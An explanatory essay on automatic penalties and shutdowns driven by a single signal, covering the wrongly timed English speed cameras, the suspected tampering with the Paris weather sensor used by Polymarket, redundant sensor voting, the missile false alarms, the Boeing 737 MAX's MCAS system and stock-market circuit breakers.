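# Automatic penalties and shutdowns that depend on one outside signal

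## How an automatic penalty tied to one outside signal works and fails

Under an automatic penalty tied to one outside signal, a single reported value, such as a price, a sensor reading or an entry on a list, triggers a fine, a shutdown or a loss of access without anyone making a further decision. Something close to this happened in England between 2021 and 2025, when roadside cameras received speed limit changes a few seconds late and wrongly flagged drivers for speeding about 2,650 times.

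Rules of this kind halt stock markets, block websites, cut welfare payments, sell off the collateral behind crypto loans and, in the last few years, activate stronger safeguards at AI companies. People adopt them because they are quick and hard to dispute. The signal is the reported value, the feed is the channel that carries it from the outside source, and the trigger is the rule that turns it into an action. The weakness of all these rules is that they act on the reported value, which can be wrong even when everything downstream of it works as designed.

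### From the condition to the penalty, and back

The process begins with a condition in the world, which in the English case is a driver exceeding the speed limit in force. A measurement of that condition produces a value, which is sent to the system that applies the rule. That system compares the value with a threshold and acts on the result. After a mistake, someone has to notice, stop further penalties and undo the old ones. A fault early in the process carries through to the penalty unless somebody has built in a check. A component whose failure alone can make the whole system act wrongly is called a single point of failure.

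On a road with variable limits, a speed camera needs both the car's speed and the limit on the overhead sign. The fault was that the limit reached the camera late, by around ten seconds according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. When the limit rose, a driver could pass a sign showing 60 mph while the camera still applied the earlier, lower limit. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* gives a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds, which may also have let people speed unpunished just after the limit fell.

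This penalty was only partly automatic. Tracy Westall, who led the official review, pointed out that the police decide on enforcement and rely on the integrity of the data they receive (Primary Ignition, *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused*, 2026). But an officer who sees only a plausible speed and a plausible limit has little reason to object, so the human check probably stopped few of the bad cases. A driver's dashcam footage revealed the mismatch, and Westall thought the fault could have stayed hidden without it.

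Avon and Somerset police alerted National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, on 25 January 2025, but ministers did not learn that the problem was national until 13 October. Four days later the company had its supplier stop sending variable-limit data to the police. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood promised refunds and the removal of licence points. Police chiefs had meanwhile told the affected forces to cancel pending cases, including those the fault had not affected, because nobody could quickly tell which cases were sound. Tens of thousands of speed awareness courses were cancelled, many times the number of false detections.

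### Honest errors, and how rare ones add up

The signal can fail in four ways: it can be wrong by accident, it can stop arriving, it can accurately measure the wrong thing, or someone can manipulate it on purpose. The result is either a false trigger, where the system acts although the condition it was meant for does not hold, or a missed trigger, where the condition holds but the system does not act. Drivers complain about false triggers, but hardly anyone complains about missed ones, so the public gets a biased picture of any such system.

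The English fault was an honest, intermittent error spread over 154 cameras. Two cameras that fail persistently can do as much damage. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, with hundreds of thousands of euro in fines.

Ministers stressed that the English error affected fewer than 0.1% of activations, about 2,650 in 6 million. That rate is tiny for a condition as common as speeding, but the same rate matters much more when the condition is rare.

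Suppose a system checks its signal once a day, and each check carries an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting that the condition holds. The chance of a clean year is 0.999 multiplied by itself 365 times, or about 69%, which leaves about a 31% chance of at least one false trigger. Now suppose the real condition occurs once in ten years and the system detects it 99% of the time. The yearly rates are then:

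- true triggers: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099
- false triggers: 365 × 0.001 = 0.365

Although the device is right 99.9% of the time, about 79% of its triggers are false (0.365 / [0.365 + 0.099]).

Better detection barely reduces the share of triggers that are false, because true events are rare. To cut that share to half, the error rate per check would have to fall to about 1 in 3,700, and to cut it to a tenth, about 1 in 33,000. Checking hourly at the original error rate would produce nearly nine false triggers a year.

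The rule can still be worth having. With these numbers, there are about 3.7 false triggers for every true one, so the rule does more good than harm if a true trigger prevents more than 3.7 times the harm that a false one causes. A smoke alarm that empties an office for ten minutes easily meets that condition, but a rule that can bankrupt somebody may not.

The example assumes that errors are independent, but real faults cluster. The English cameras went wrong when displayed limits changed rapidly, and a device with a stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading tomorrow as today. If errors were independent, waiting a day for a second bad reading before acting would cut false triggers to about one in 2,700 years, but clustering makes them more frequent than that.

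### When the feed goes silent

A feed can stop for commercial reasons that have nothing to do with the condition it reports. In 2026, franceinfo's *Un matin, plus rien !* reported that some 400,000 home weather stations had stopped working in mid-May because of a commercial dispute between their maker, La Crosse Technology, and eMessage, the company that broadcast the weather information. No penalty depended on those stations. When a penalty does depend on a feed, the designers have to decide beforehand what the system will do if the feed stops. A fail-open system lets the activity continue, and a fail-closed system stops it. A system can also keep using the last value it received, even if nobody chose that design, as in effect happened for ten seconds in the English camera fault.

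Whether the system is designed to fail open or fail closed, someone has an incentive to cut the signal. If it fails open, losing the signal triggers no penalty, which benefits anyone who expects one. If it fails closed, losing the signal triggers the penalty or shutdown, which benefits a rival or an attacker who wants the activity stopped.

After October 2025 the English cameras were in practice failing open. Traffic kept moving under the variable limits, but the data needed for fines no longer reached the police. The public did not learn of this for two months. Lightwood explained that the government had not wanted to "undermine public confidence in enforcement and risk impacting driver behaviour" before a solution was ready. This makes sense because failing open does the least harm while few people know about it, but it meant that the limits deterred drivers only as long as they didn't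 know about the failure.

The repair was also late. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) described a data check that would prevent wrongful prosecutions. Ten months later, Ames (2026), in *Speed camera go-slow continues*, found that the fix was still not in place, that ministers could give no date for it and that speeding drivers were escaping prosecution. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, the official status that makes their data easy to use as evidence, after tests showed a possible further fault. National Highways' modelling put the probability of the circumstances that would cause it at no more than 0.1%, and the government had no evidence that it had ever affected a real case, but ministers said they would not accept even a hypothetical risk of a wrongful prosecution. Their decision stopped both false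 and correct triggers at 154 cameras, leaving patrols and mobile cameras to fill the gap.

### A correct reading of the wrong thing

Some of the drivers in Lightwood's account had not had enough time to respond to a new limit. The recorded speed and the recorded limit may both have been correct in their cases. The law is meant to penalize drivers who disregard a limit, but a camera cannot measure whether a driver had a fair chance to obey it.

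More accurate equipment or extra sensors would not fix this failure, because ten cameras at the same spot would all have given the same reading. The fix has to be in the rule, for instance a grace period after each change, though that also lets some real speeders through. Any rule that acts on a stand-in for the condition has to trade false triggers against missed ones, and no threshold eliminates both when the stand-in does not always match the condition.

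### When moving the signal pays

The clearest recent example of suspected manipulation involves a payout instead of a fine, but the mechanism is the same. The prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events, settled bets on the day's temperature in Paris using a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport, according to Euronews (2026). The reading jumped four degrees in twelve minutes to 22°C on 6 April 2026, and spiked to 22°C again on 15 April. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader had staked $119 on the second rise and made $21,398, and the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

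Météo-France, the national weather service, complained to the police. People online suggested that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter. Tampering remains a suspicion, and Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) noted in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that nobody had confirmed the cause.

It would not have been difficult. A fence one metre high stood around the sensor, beside a public road, and no surveillance camera covered the spot, according to Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). Manipulation is profitable when

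expected gain from causing or preventing the action > cost of moving the signal + expected punishment,

where the expected punishment is the chance of suffering it multiplied by its size. Put the gain at $21,000, take success as certain and allow $50 for a hairdryer. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, the punishment has to be worth more than about $210,000 to deter someone who thinks only about money.

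Different people control how well a signal is protected and how much someone can gain by tampering with it. Météo-France guarded its sensor as an instrument for airlines and pilots, and nobody stood to gain by warming it until Polymarket took bets on its readings. The betting raised the gain but left the sensor's protection unchanged. Every further contract or penalty attached to the same reading raises the gain again, while a hairdryer to warm the sensor costs the same as before. A signal can therefore be safe for years in its original use and then become worth attacking because of a decision its operator had no part in.

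Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. Aakash Gupta, a prediction-market analyst whom Clubic cites, thought this pointless because the market still relied on one exposed data point and had no means of its own to check the reading. He seems right about the structure, since the bets would still depend on one thermometer even if better guarding at Le Bourget made an attack harder.

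### Why irreversible actions make each error dearer

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from an automated decision as a product of three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm when the level of automation is A, and E[S | H] is the expected size of the harm. Under the model's assumptions, P(H | F, A) equals the chance that a faulty output gets carried out. With an automatic trigger, nothing checks the output before it is carried out, so this chance is close to 1, and the designer can only make errors rarer or less harmful.

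Errors do less harm when the penalty can be reversed. The daily check described earlier averages 0.365 false triggers a year. If each one costs its victim $1 million and nothing can be undone, the expected loss is $365,000 a year. If nine-tenths of the money can be returned, the expected loss falls to $36,500, even though the sensor is no more accurate. People can't use what they learn later to correct an irreversible action. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down because of one sensor's false reading, and the resulting crashes could not be undone. Once a program has sold a borrower's collateral, as in the liquidations on the crypto lending service Aave, the borrower depends on somebody's willingness to pay compensation.

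Even a speeding fine is only partly reversible. The state can refund the money and remove the points, but a driver may also have paid more for insurance. The transport minister Lord Hendy indicated that wrongly fined drivers might recover such losses, but that it would be up to them to prove the losses, according to The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped*.

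The formula assumes that harm comes only from failures, and only when someone or something carries out the faulty output, so it leaves out missed triggers and accurate readings of the wrong thing. Its worked example is also weak evidence. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah divide that loss by an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million and an automation factor of 0.9 to get a 98% chance of failure per release, which treats the loss from one disastrous release as the average. Their estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million has the same problem. They present the framework as theory that still needs empirical testing.

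### The case for one signal and no discretion

The Knight Capital case also supports automatic action. The firm lost nearly $10 million a minute before its operators stopped the software, and the oversight that Srivastava and Sah recommend includes a switch with a five-minute halt trigger. When harm grows that fast, a committee that takes an hour to reach the right decision is little help. High volume is another reason to automate. The affected English cameras recorded about 6 million activations in four years, or about 4,100 a day, far too many to investigate each from scratch.

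A single signal also makes the rule clear. Everyone subject to it can look up the value, see how far it is from the threshold and keep a safe distance. When a rule uses several sources, someone has to decide which to believe if they disagree, and an official with discretion may be swayed by whoever has the most influence. A fixed rule based on one public number applies equally to large and small firms, and anyone can check afterwards whether it was applied that way.

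The best argument for an automatic penalty is probably commitment. Imposing a penalty often hurts the enforcer too. A regulator that shuts down a large company has to face its workers, its customers and the ministers who field their complaints, so when the penalty is due, waiving it just this once looks sensible. The company can foresee this, so it takes the threat less seriously from the start and is less careful, which makes it more likely that a penalty will come due. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. An automatic trigger prevents it because nobody has the power to waive the penalty when it comes due. If an official can override the trigger, even only for obvious errors, there will be lobbying over which errors count as obvious.

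Making a penalty automatic has two drawbacks. First, a company that cannot bargain over the penalty has more reason to try to influence the signal, so a more binding penalty needs a signal that is harder to influence. Second, after the damage is done, people tend to bring back the judgement that the rule excluded. In England, this took the form of an instruction to cancel cases wholesale, nearly nine months after the first police warning, when separating the guilty from the innocent would have taken too long to attempt.

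## Sensors that must agree, from missile warning to the Boeing 737 MAX

The oldest defence against one bad signal is to install several sensors and act only when enough of them agree. The mathematics behind it goes back to lectures that John von Neumann gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He wanted to know how a machine can give dependable answers when every part sometimes makes an error.

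Such errors accumulate unless they are corrected. Von Neumann gave the example of a memory cell that has a small chance of flipping at every step. If that chance is 1%, the cell has only about a 57% chance of holding the right value after 100 steps, little better than chance. He proposed running the same data through three identical machines and accepting any result that at least two of them produced.

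### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three sensors is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. A majority vote goes wrong in two cases:

- exactly two sensors are wrong, with probability 3q²(1 − q), because there are three possible pairs
- all three are wrong, with probability q³

These add up to 3q² − 2q³. With q = 0.001, the vote is wrong about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 times in a million for a single sensor.

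The component that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann showed that if it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the whole arrangement errs with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³), where q is the error probability of each sensor. If the counter is no more reliable than the sensors, with ε = q = 0.001, the total is 0.001003, slightly worse than one sensor without voting, because the counter is now a single point of failure. Von Neumann avoided this by carrying every message on a large bundle of lines, so that no single part produced the final answer, but this required many more components.

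Majority voting is only one possible rule. Let f be the chance that a sensor reports a condition that is absent, and m the chance that it misses a condition that is present. With f = 0.001 and m = 0.01, the common rules compare as follows.

| Sensors that must report the condition | Chance of a false trigger | Chance of a missed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | f = 0.001 | m = 0.01 |
| One out of two | 2f − f² ≈ 0.002 | m² = 0.0001 |
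| Two out of two | f² = 0.000001 | 2m − m² ≈ 0.02 |
| Two out of three | 3f² − 2f³ ≈ 0.000003 | 3m² − 2m³ ≈ 0.0003 |

Adding a second sensor always reduces one kind of error and increases the other. One-out-of-two voting, which acts when either sensor triggers, suits a machine that can be stopped with little harm but is dangerous to leave running. Two-out-of-two voting, which acts only when both sensors trigger, suits an action that would be disastrous if taken by mistake. Reducing both kinds of error together requires a third sensor. In the daily check described earlier, where 79% of triggers were false, two-out-of-three voting would reduce that share to about 1%.

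When two sensors disagree, they show that something is wrong but not which of them is at fault, so designers also need a safe fallback for disagreement. Sweden's state railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their outputs differed. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for the slats and flaps on its wings and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart, because the crew could fly and land without it. The two industries chose opposite fallbacks because a train can stop on the track but an aircraft has to keep flying. Designers face a similar choice when one of three sensors stops sending a signal. Requiring both remaining sensors to agree causes more missed triggers, while acting on either one causes more false triggers.

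### Faults that the sensors share

All of these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. When von Neumann dropped that assumption, the best bound he could give for three lines with error q each was 3q plus the error of the vote counter, which is no improvement on a single line.

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong at the same time. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's faults are shared by all three sensors. The shared faults make the vote fail with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Independent faults add 3 × 0.00095², or about 0.000003. The total is about 5 in 100,000, which is 19 times better than one sensor but nearly 18 times worse than the formula predicts.

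Extra sensors barely help at that point. A majority of five would remove almost all of the independent error but would not reduce the 5 in 100,000 from shared faults. With q = 0.001, shared faults dominate once they exceed about 0.3% of the total, and few designers could claim to know that their figure is below that.

In November 2014, ice jammed two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 as it climbed out of Bilbao. The two small vanes, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, stuck at nearly the same position. Because they agreed, the flight computers used their readings and ignored the third sensor, which was working. The computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

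### Programs written apart that fail together

Three copies of one program fail on the same inputs. N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, tries to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from one specification and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

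Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single set used for all of them might have removed the mistakes they had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared them with a heavily tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values differed.

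Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, joint failures would be expected on only about 127 inputs. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, because the test statistic was 100.51 and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

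The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. People working separately made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were difficult.

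Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalize too far from the one small problem they had tested. They concluded that voting between programs is less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about their work.

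Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that a manufacturer cannot prove by testing that its own versions are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need. To observe directly that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would have to run it for around a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years on one machine. A claim of independence at that level is therefore an assumption.

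AI coding agents have since made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three.

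Of the groups behind that average, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each on average for the totals to add up, and the worst group failed 419 times. So voting removed nearly all of the individual mistakes, including those of one program with 10,469 failures, but barely reduced one block of shared failures. Most of that block probably comes from a single geometrical error, in which programs computed the circle passing through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them. The error appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by agents from different companies. Ron and colleagues see the result as strong support for N-version programming, which is fair if the aim is to lower the average, but voting barely protects a group whose members share the error.

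### Why liars need more redundancy than broken parts

Voting also requires every receiver that counts the votes to get the same readings. A faulty part can prevent this by sending different values to different receivers. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared this problem to that of generals besieging a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors.

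Suppose a commander with two lieutenants orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, because he hears the same words in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, and more discussion between them doesn't help.

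Adding a fourth general solves the problem, because each lieutenant can then compare three versions of the order, and all the loyal ones find the same majority. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors when messages are unsigned.

A system needs fewer parts to survive ordinary breakdowns. If f parts may fall silent and every receiver can tell that they have, f + 1 parts are enough, because one still works. If f parts may give wrong values but each gives the same value to every receiver, 2f + 1 are enough, because the correct parts outnumber the faulty ones. A part that gives different values to different receivers is harder to tolerate, because it can make them reach different conclusions. Tolerating one fault takes two, three and four parts in the three cases, and tolerating two faults takes three, five and seven.

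Unforgeable signatures remove most of this overhead. A lieutenant can show his colleague the order the commander signed, and two contradictory signed orders expose the commander as a traitor. With signed orders, Lamport and colleagues found a solution for any number of traitors, but each additional traitor the system must tolerate adds a round of messages and delays the decision.

If every computer reads the same broken radar, the generals' method can at best ensure that they all use the same wrong number, so a missile defence needs several radars as well as several computers. Even a working sensor can make the computers disagree if its value changes while they are reading it, because one may get the old value and another the new one. Similarly, the English speed cameras applied a limit that the sign above the road no longer showed.

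The formula 3q² − 2q³ is of little use for assessing deliberate manipulation, because an attacker doesn't pick sensors at random. Security against an attacker depends on how hard it is to corrupt the two most vulnerable of the three sensors. If a Paris airport had put three thermometers behind the same low fence, an attacker would have needed only a second hairdryer. Designers face the same question when they take the median of several price sources or require a quorum of signers to license an AI chip.

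### The missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. UPI (2019) reported that the system had treated a launch drill as a real attack. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, traced the alarm to routine testing on an overworked computer system. As designed, the computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and fighter aircraft took off. Officers then checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which reported no missiles.

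On 3 June 1980 a similar warning reached the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The number of missiles on its screens kept changing with no sensible pattern, and the sensors again showed nothing. Another false warning came three days later. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), staff kept the second alarm from leading to a formal conference on the threat, but some bomber crews had already started their engines.

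The cause was a failing computer chip in the equipment that sent messages to the command posts. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), blamed the wider problems on poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. Four years later, GAO testified that the chip had cost 46 cents and that repairing the hardware, test procedures and test facilities had cost over $16 million. GAO also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

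The drill and the chip both introduced false data downstream of the sensors, so more radars, or a better vote between them, would not have helped. The staff discovered the error by contacting the stations directly, which bypassed the computers that held the false data. A second source is useful as a check only if its report reaches the decision-maker by a separate route.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed any launch. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

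American commanders had a general rule against this kind of error, called dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics should both detect an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radar later picks up the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds can fool the satellites but does not look like a missile to radar. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as an attack, but the moon would not have fooled an infrared satellite looking for hot exhaust. The rule is a two-out-of-two vote between sensors chosen so that the same fault rarely affects both.

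Requiring two sensors to agree increases the chance of missing a real attack, as the table shows, and it also delays confirmation. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a ground radar cannot detect it until it rises above the horizon, so waiting for the second sensor uses up minutes that leaders may want for their decision.

In all of these cases, people held the decision to launch. The automatic part went no further than warnings, conference calls and crews starting their engines, all of which somebody could reverse. Petrov had no authority to launch. His strongest reason for doubt was that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. That was not a sensor reading, so an automatic trigger could have included it only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

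All of these alarms were false, so people inclined to doubt them were bound to be right. Despite the good record of human judgement here, nobody knows how often the same officers would have dismissed a real attack.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

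The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight and switched sides between flights. Alternating gave no protection, because a bad reading was as likely on any given flight as with one sensor, and MCAS did not compare the two. During development Boeing had also increased how far one activation could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate repeatedly for as long as the reading stayed high. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken activation and counter it within seconds, which made a single sensor look acceptable.

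On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high from the start. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and reached Jakarta safely.

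After that crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told pilots to use those switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off. The pilots used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. When they restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the reading, while American investigators thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

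Neither aircraft was flying at the high angles of attack for which Boeing had designed MCAS. Airliners rarely fly at such angles, and when a condition is rare, a large share of activations is likely to be false. Pilots were also a weaker check than Boeing had assumed. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals, and because of a software mistake, the alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display.

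Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

Boeing replaced the single sensor with a two-out-of-two rule, so MCAS now activates only when both sensors agree. It will fail to activate when needed more often, because a fault in either sensor disables it. This is a good trade because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS, whereas false triggers, which were much more likely under the original design, had twice proved fatal.

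The two vanes are still of the same type, and ice could freeze both at matching angles, as it did on the Lufthansa Airbus. European regulators pressed for a third source, and Boeing agreed to develop one that calculates the angle of attack from other flight measurements. A third vane could have frozen along with the other two, though it would have been simpler. In December 2022, the US Congress required airlines to install the calculated source on existing MAX aircraft within three years of the FAA's approval of the largest model, the 737-10.

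## Trading halts and credit-rating clauses in financial markets

Stock traders who know that falling prices can halt the market may sell before a halt they expect, and their selling can push prices down further. Contracts tied to credit ratings have a related problem, because the payments that a downgrade triggers can weaken the company further. In both cases the rule can affect the signal it depends on, so it can do damage even when the signal is accurate.

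### Why exchanges stop trading

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force found that the disorder had amounted to an unplanned halt once buyers ran out, and argued for designing halts in advance, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms. In 1988 the exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that stop trading across the market after a large fall. A halt gives buyers time to notice that shares have become cheap and to find the money to buy them.

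The first rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. In 1988 those were falls of 12% and 19%, but as the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997. When the rule first halted trading, on 27 October that year, 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, so although the index was accurate, the threshold no longer marked an emergency. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow dropped another 200 points, and the market closed early for the day.

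In 1998 the exchanges changed the triggers for halting trading to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, which turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, while some shares traded for as little as one cent. A 10% fall would not have halted trading either, because that rule did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash began at 2:32.

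The present rule dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies.

| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Each morning, the service that distributes share prices for the exchanges calculates the three thresholds. From 9:30 a.m., it receives a new value of the index every second. If the index has fallen 7%, the service sends a message and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. Fifteen minutes later, they begin auctions to set new opening prices. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

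The market-wide trading-halt rule began as a pilot that was due to expire on 18 March 2022, according to a release from the SEC, the American markets regulator. The SEC made it permanent that month. Longer trading hours may now require a change to the rule. In December 2025, Nasdaq asked the SEC for permission to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays, but index monitoring under the rule starts only at 9:30 a.m.

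### One index as the signal

The MWCB Working Group considered replacing the index with something people can trade directly, such as SPY, a large fund that holds the same shares. It decided against this because a burst of orders can distort the price of a single product. On 21 December 2020, SPY jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. Moving the index by as much would require moving the share prices of hundreds of companies, which makes manipulation far more expensive.

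The index calculation can fail more easily than the market it measures. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, calculates it separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London and compares the results. This protects against a power cut or a broken cable, but a mistake in the company's method could affect all three centres. Despite these backups, the working group called the calculation a single point of failure and recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index too. S&P said it intended to arrange this.

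The index can also be out of date just after the market opens, because it uses each company's previous closing price until that company's shares start trading. If companies making up half of the index open 10% lower and the rest have not yet opened, the index falls only 5%. The half that has opened would have to fall 14% to trigger a halt.

### 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, American regulators also approved price limits for individual securities. Under the "limit up-limit down" rule, a share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for the largest companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

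Before the market opened on Monday 24 August 2015, SPY had fallen more than 5% and the main S&P 500 futures contract had hit its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). There were 1,278 of these pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 80% of them involved exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, an SEC official said in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

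The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because professional traders profit from any gap. If the fund becomes cheap, they buy it and sell those shares. That morning, nearly half of the securities held by these funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of the exchange's own safeguards against a disorderly opening. Traders could no longer tell what a fund was worth or sell the shares it held to protect themselves. The exchange's safeguards had removed the prices that kept another safeguard from triggering. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair noted in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

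Delayed openings can't explain everything, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, and all the stocks it holds are listed on Nasdaq. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attributed the pauses to a surge in trading and the withdrawal of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. This fits a market-wide panic better than a thousand separate problems, but a rule based on one security at a time can't distinguish the two.

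S&P later changed its index to use prices from all exchanges instead of waiting for a price from the exchange where each share is listed. This mattered on 16 March 2020, when the index fell 7% within a second or so of the opening, before the opening auctions for most of its companies' shares had finished.

### China's four-day rule

China introduced a market-wide trading halt rule on 1 January 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

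On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5% and trading paused. Within ten minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the same thing happened faster, and the market closed for the day about half an hour after opening, including a pause of about 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the rule had not caused the fall but had drawn prices towards the threshold and done more harm than good.

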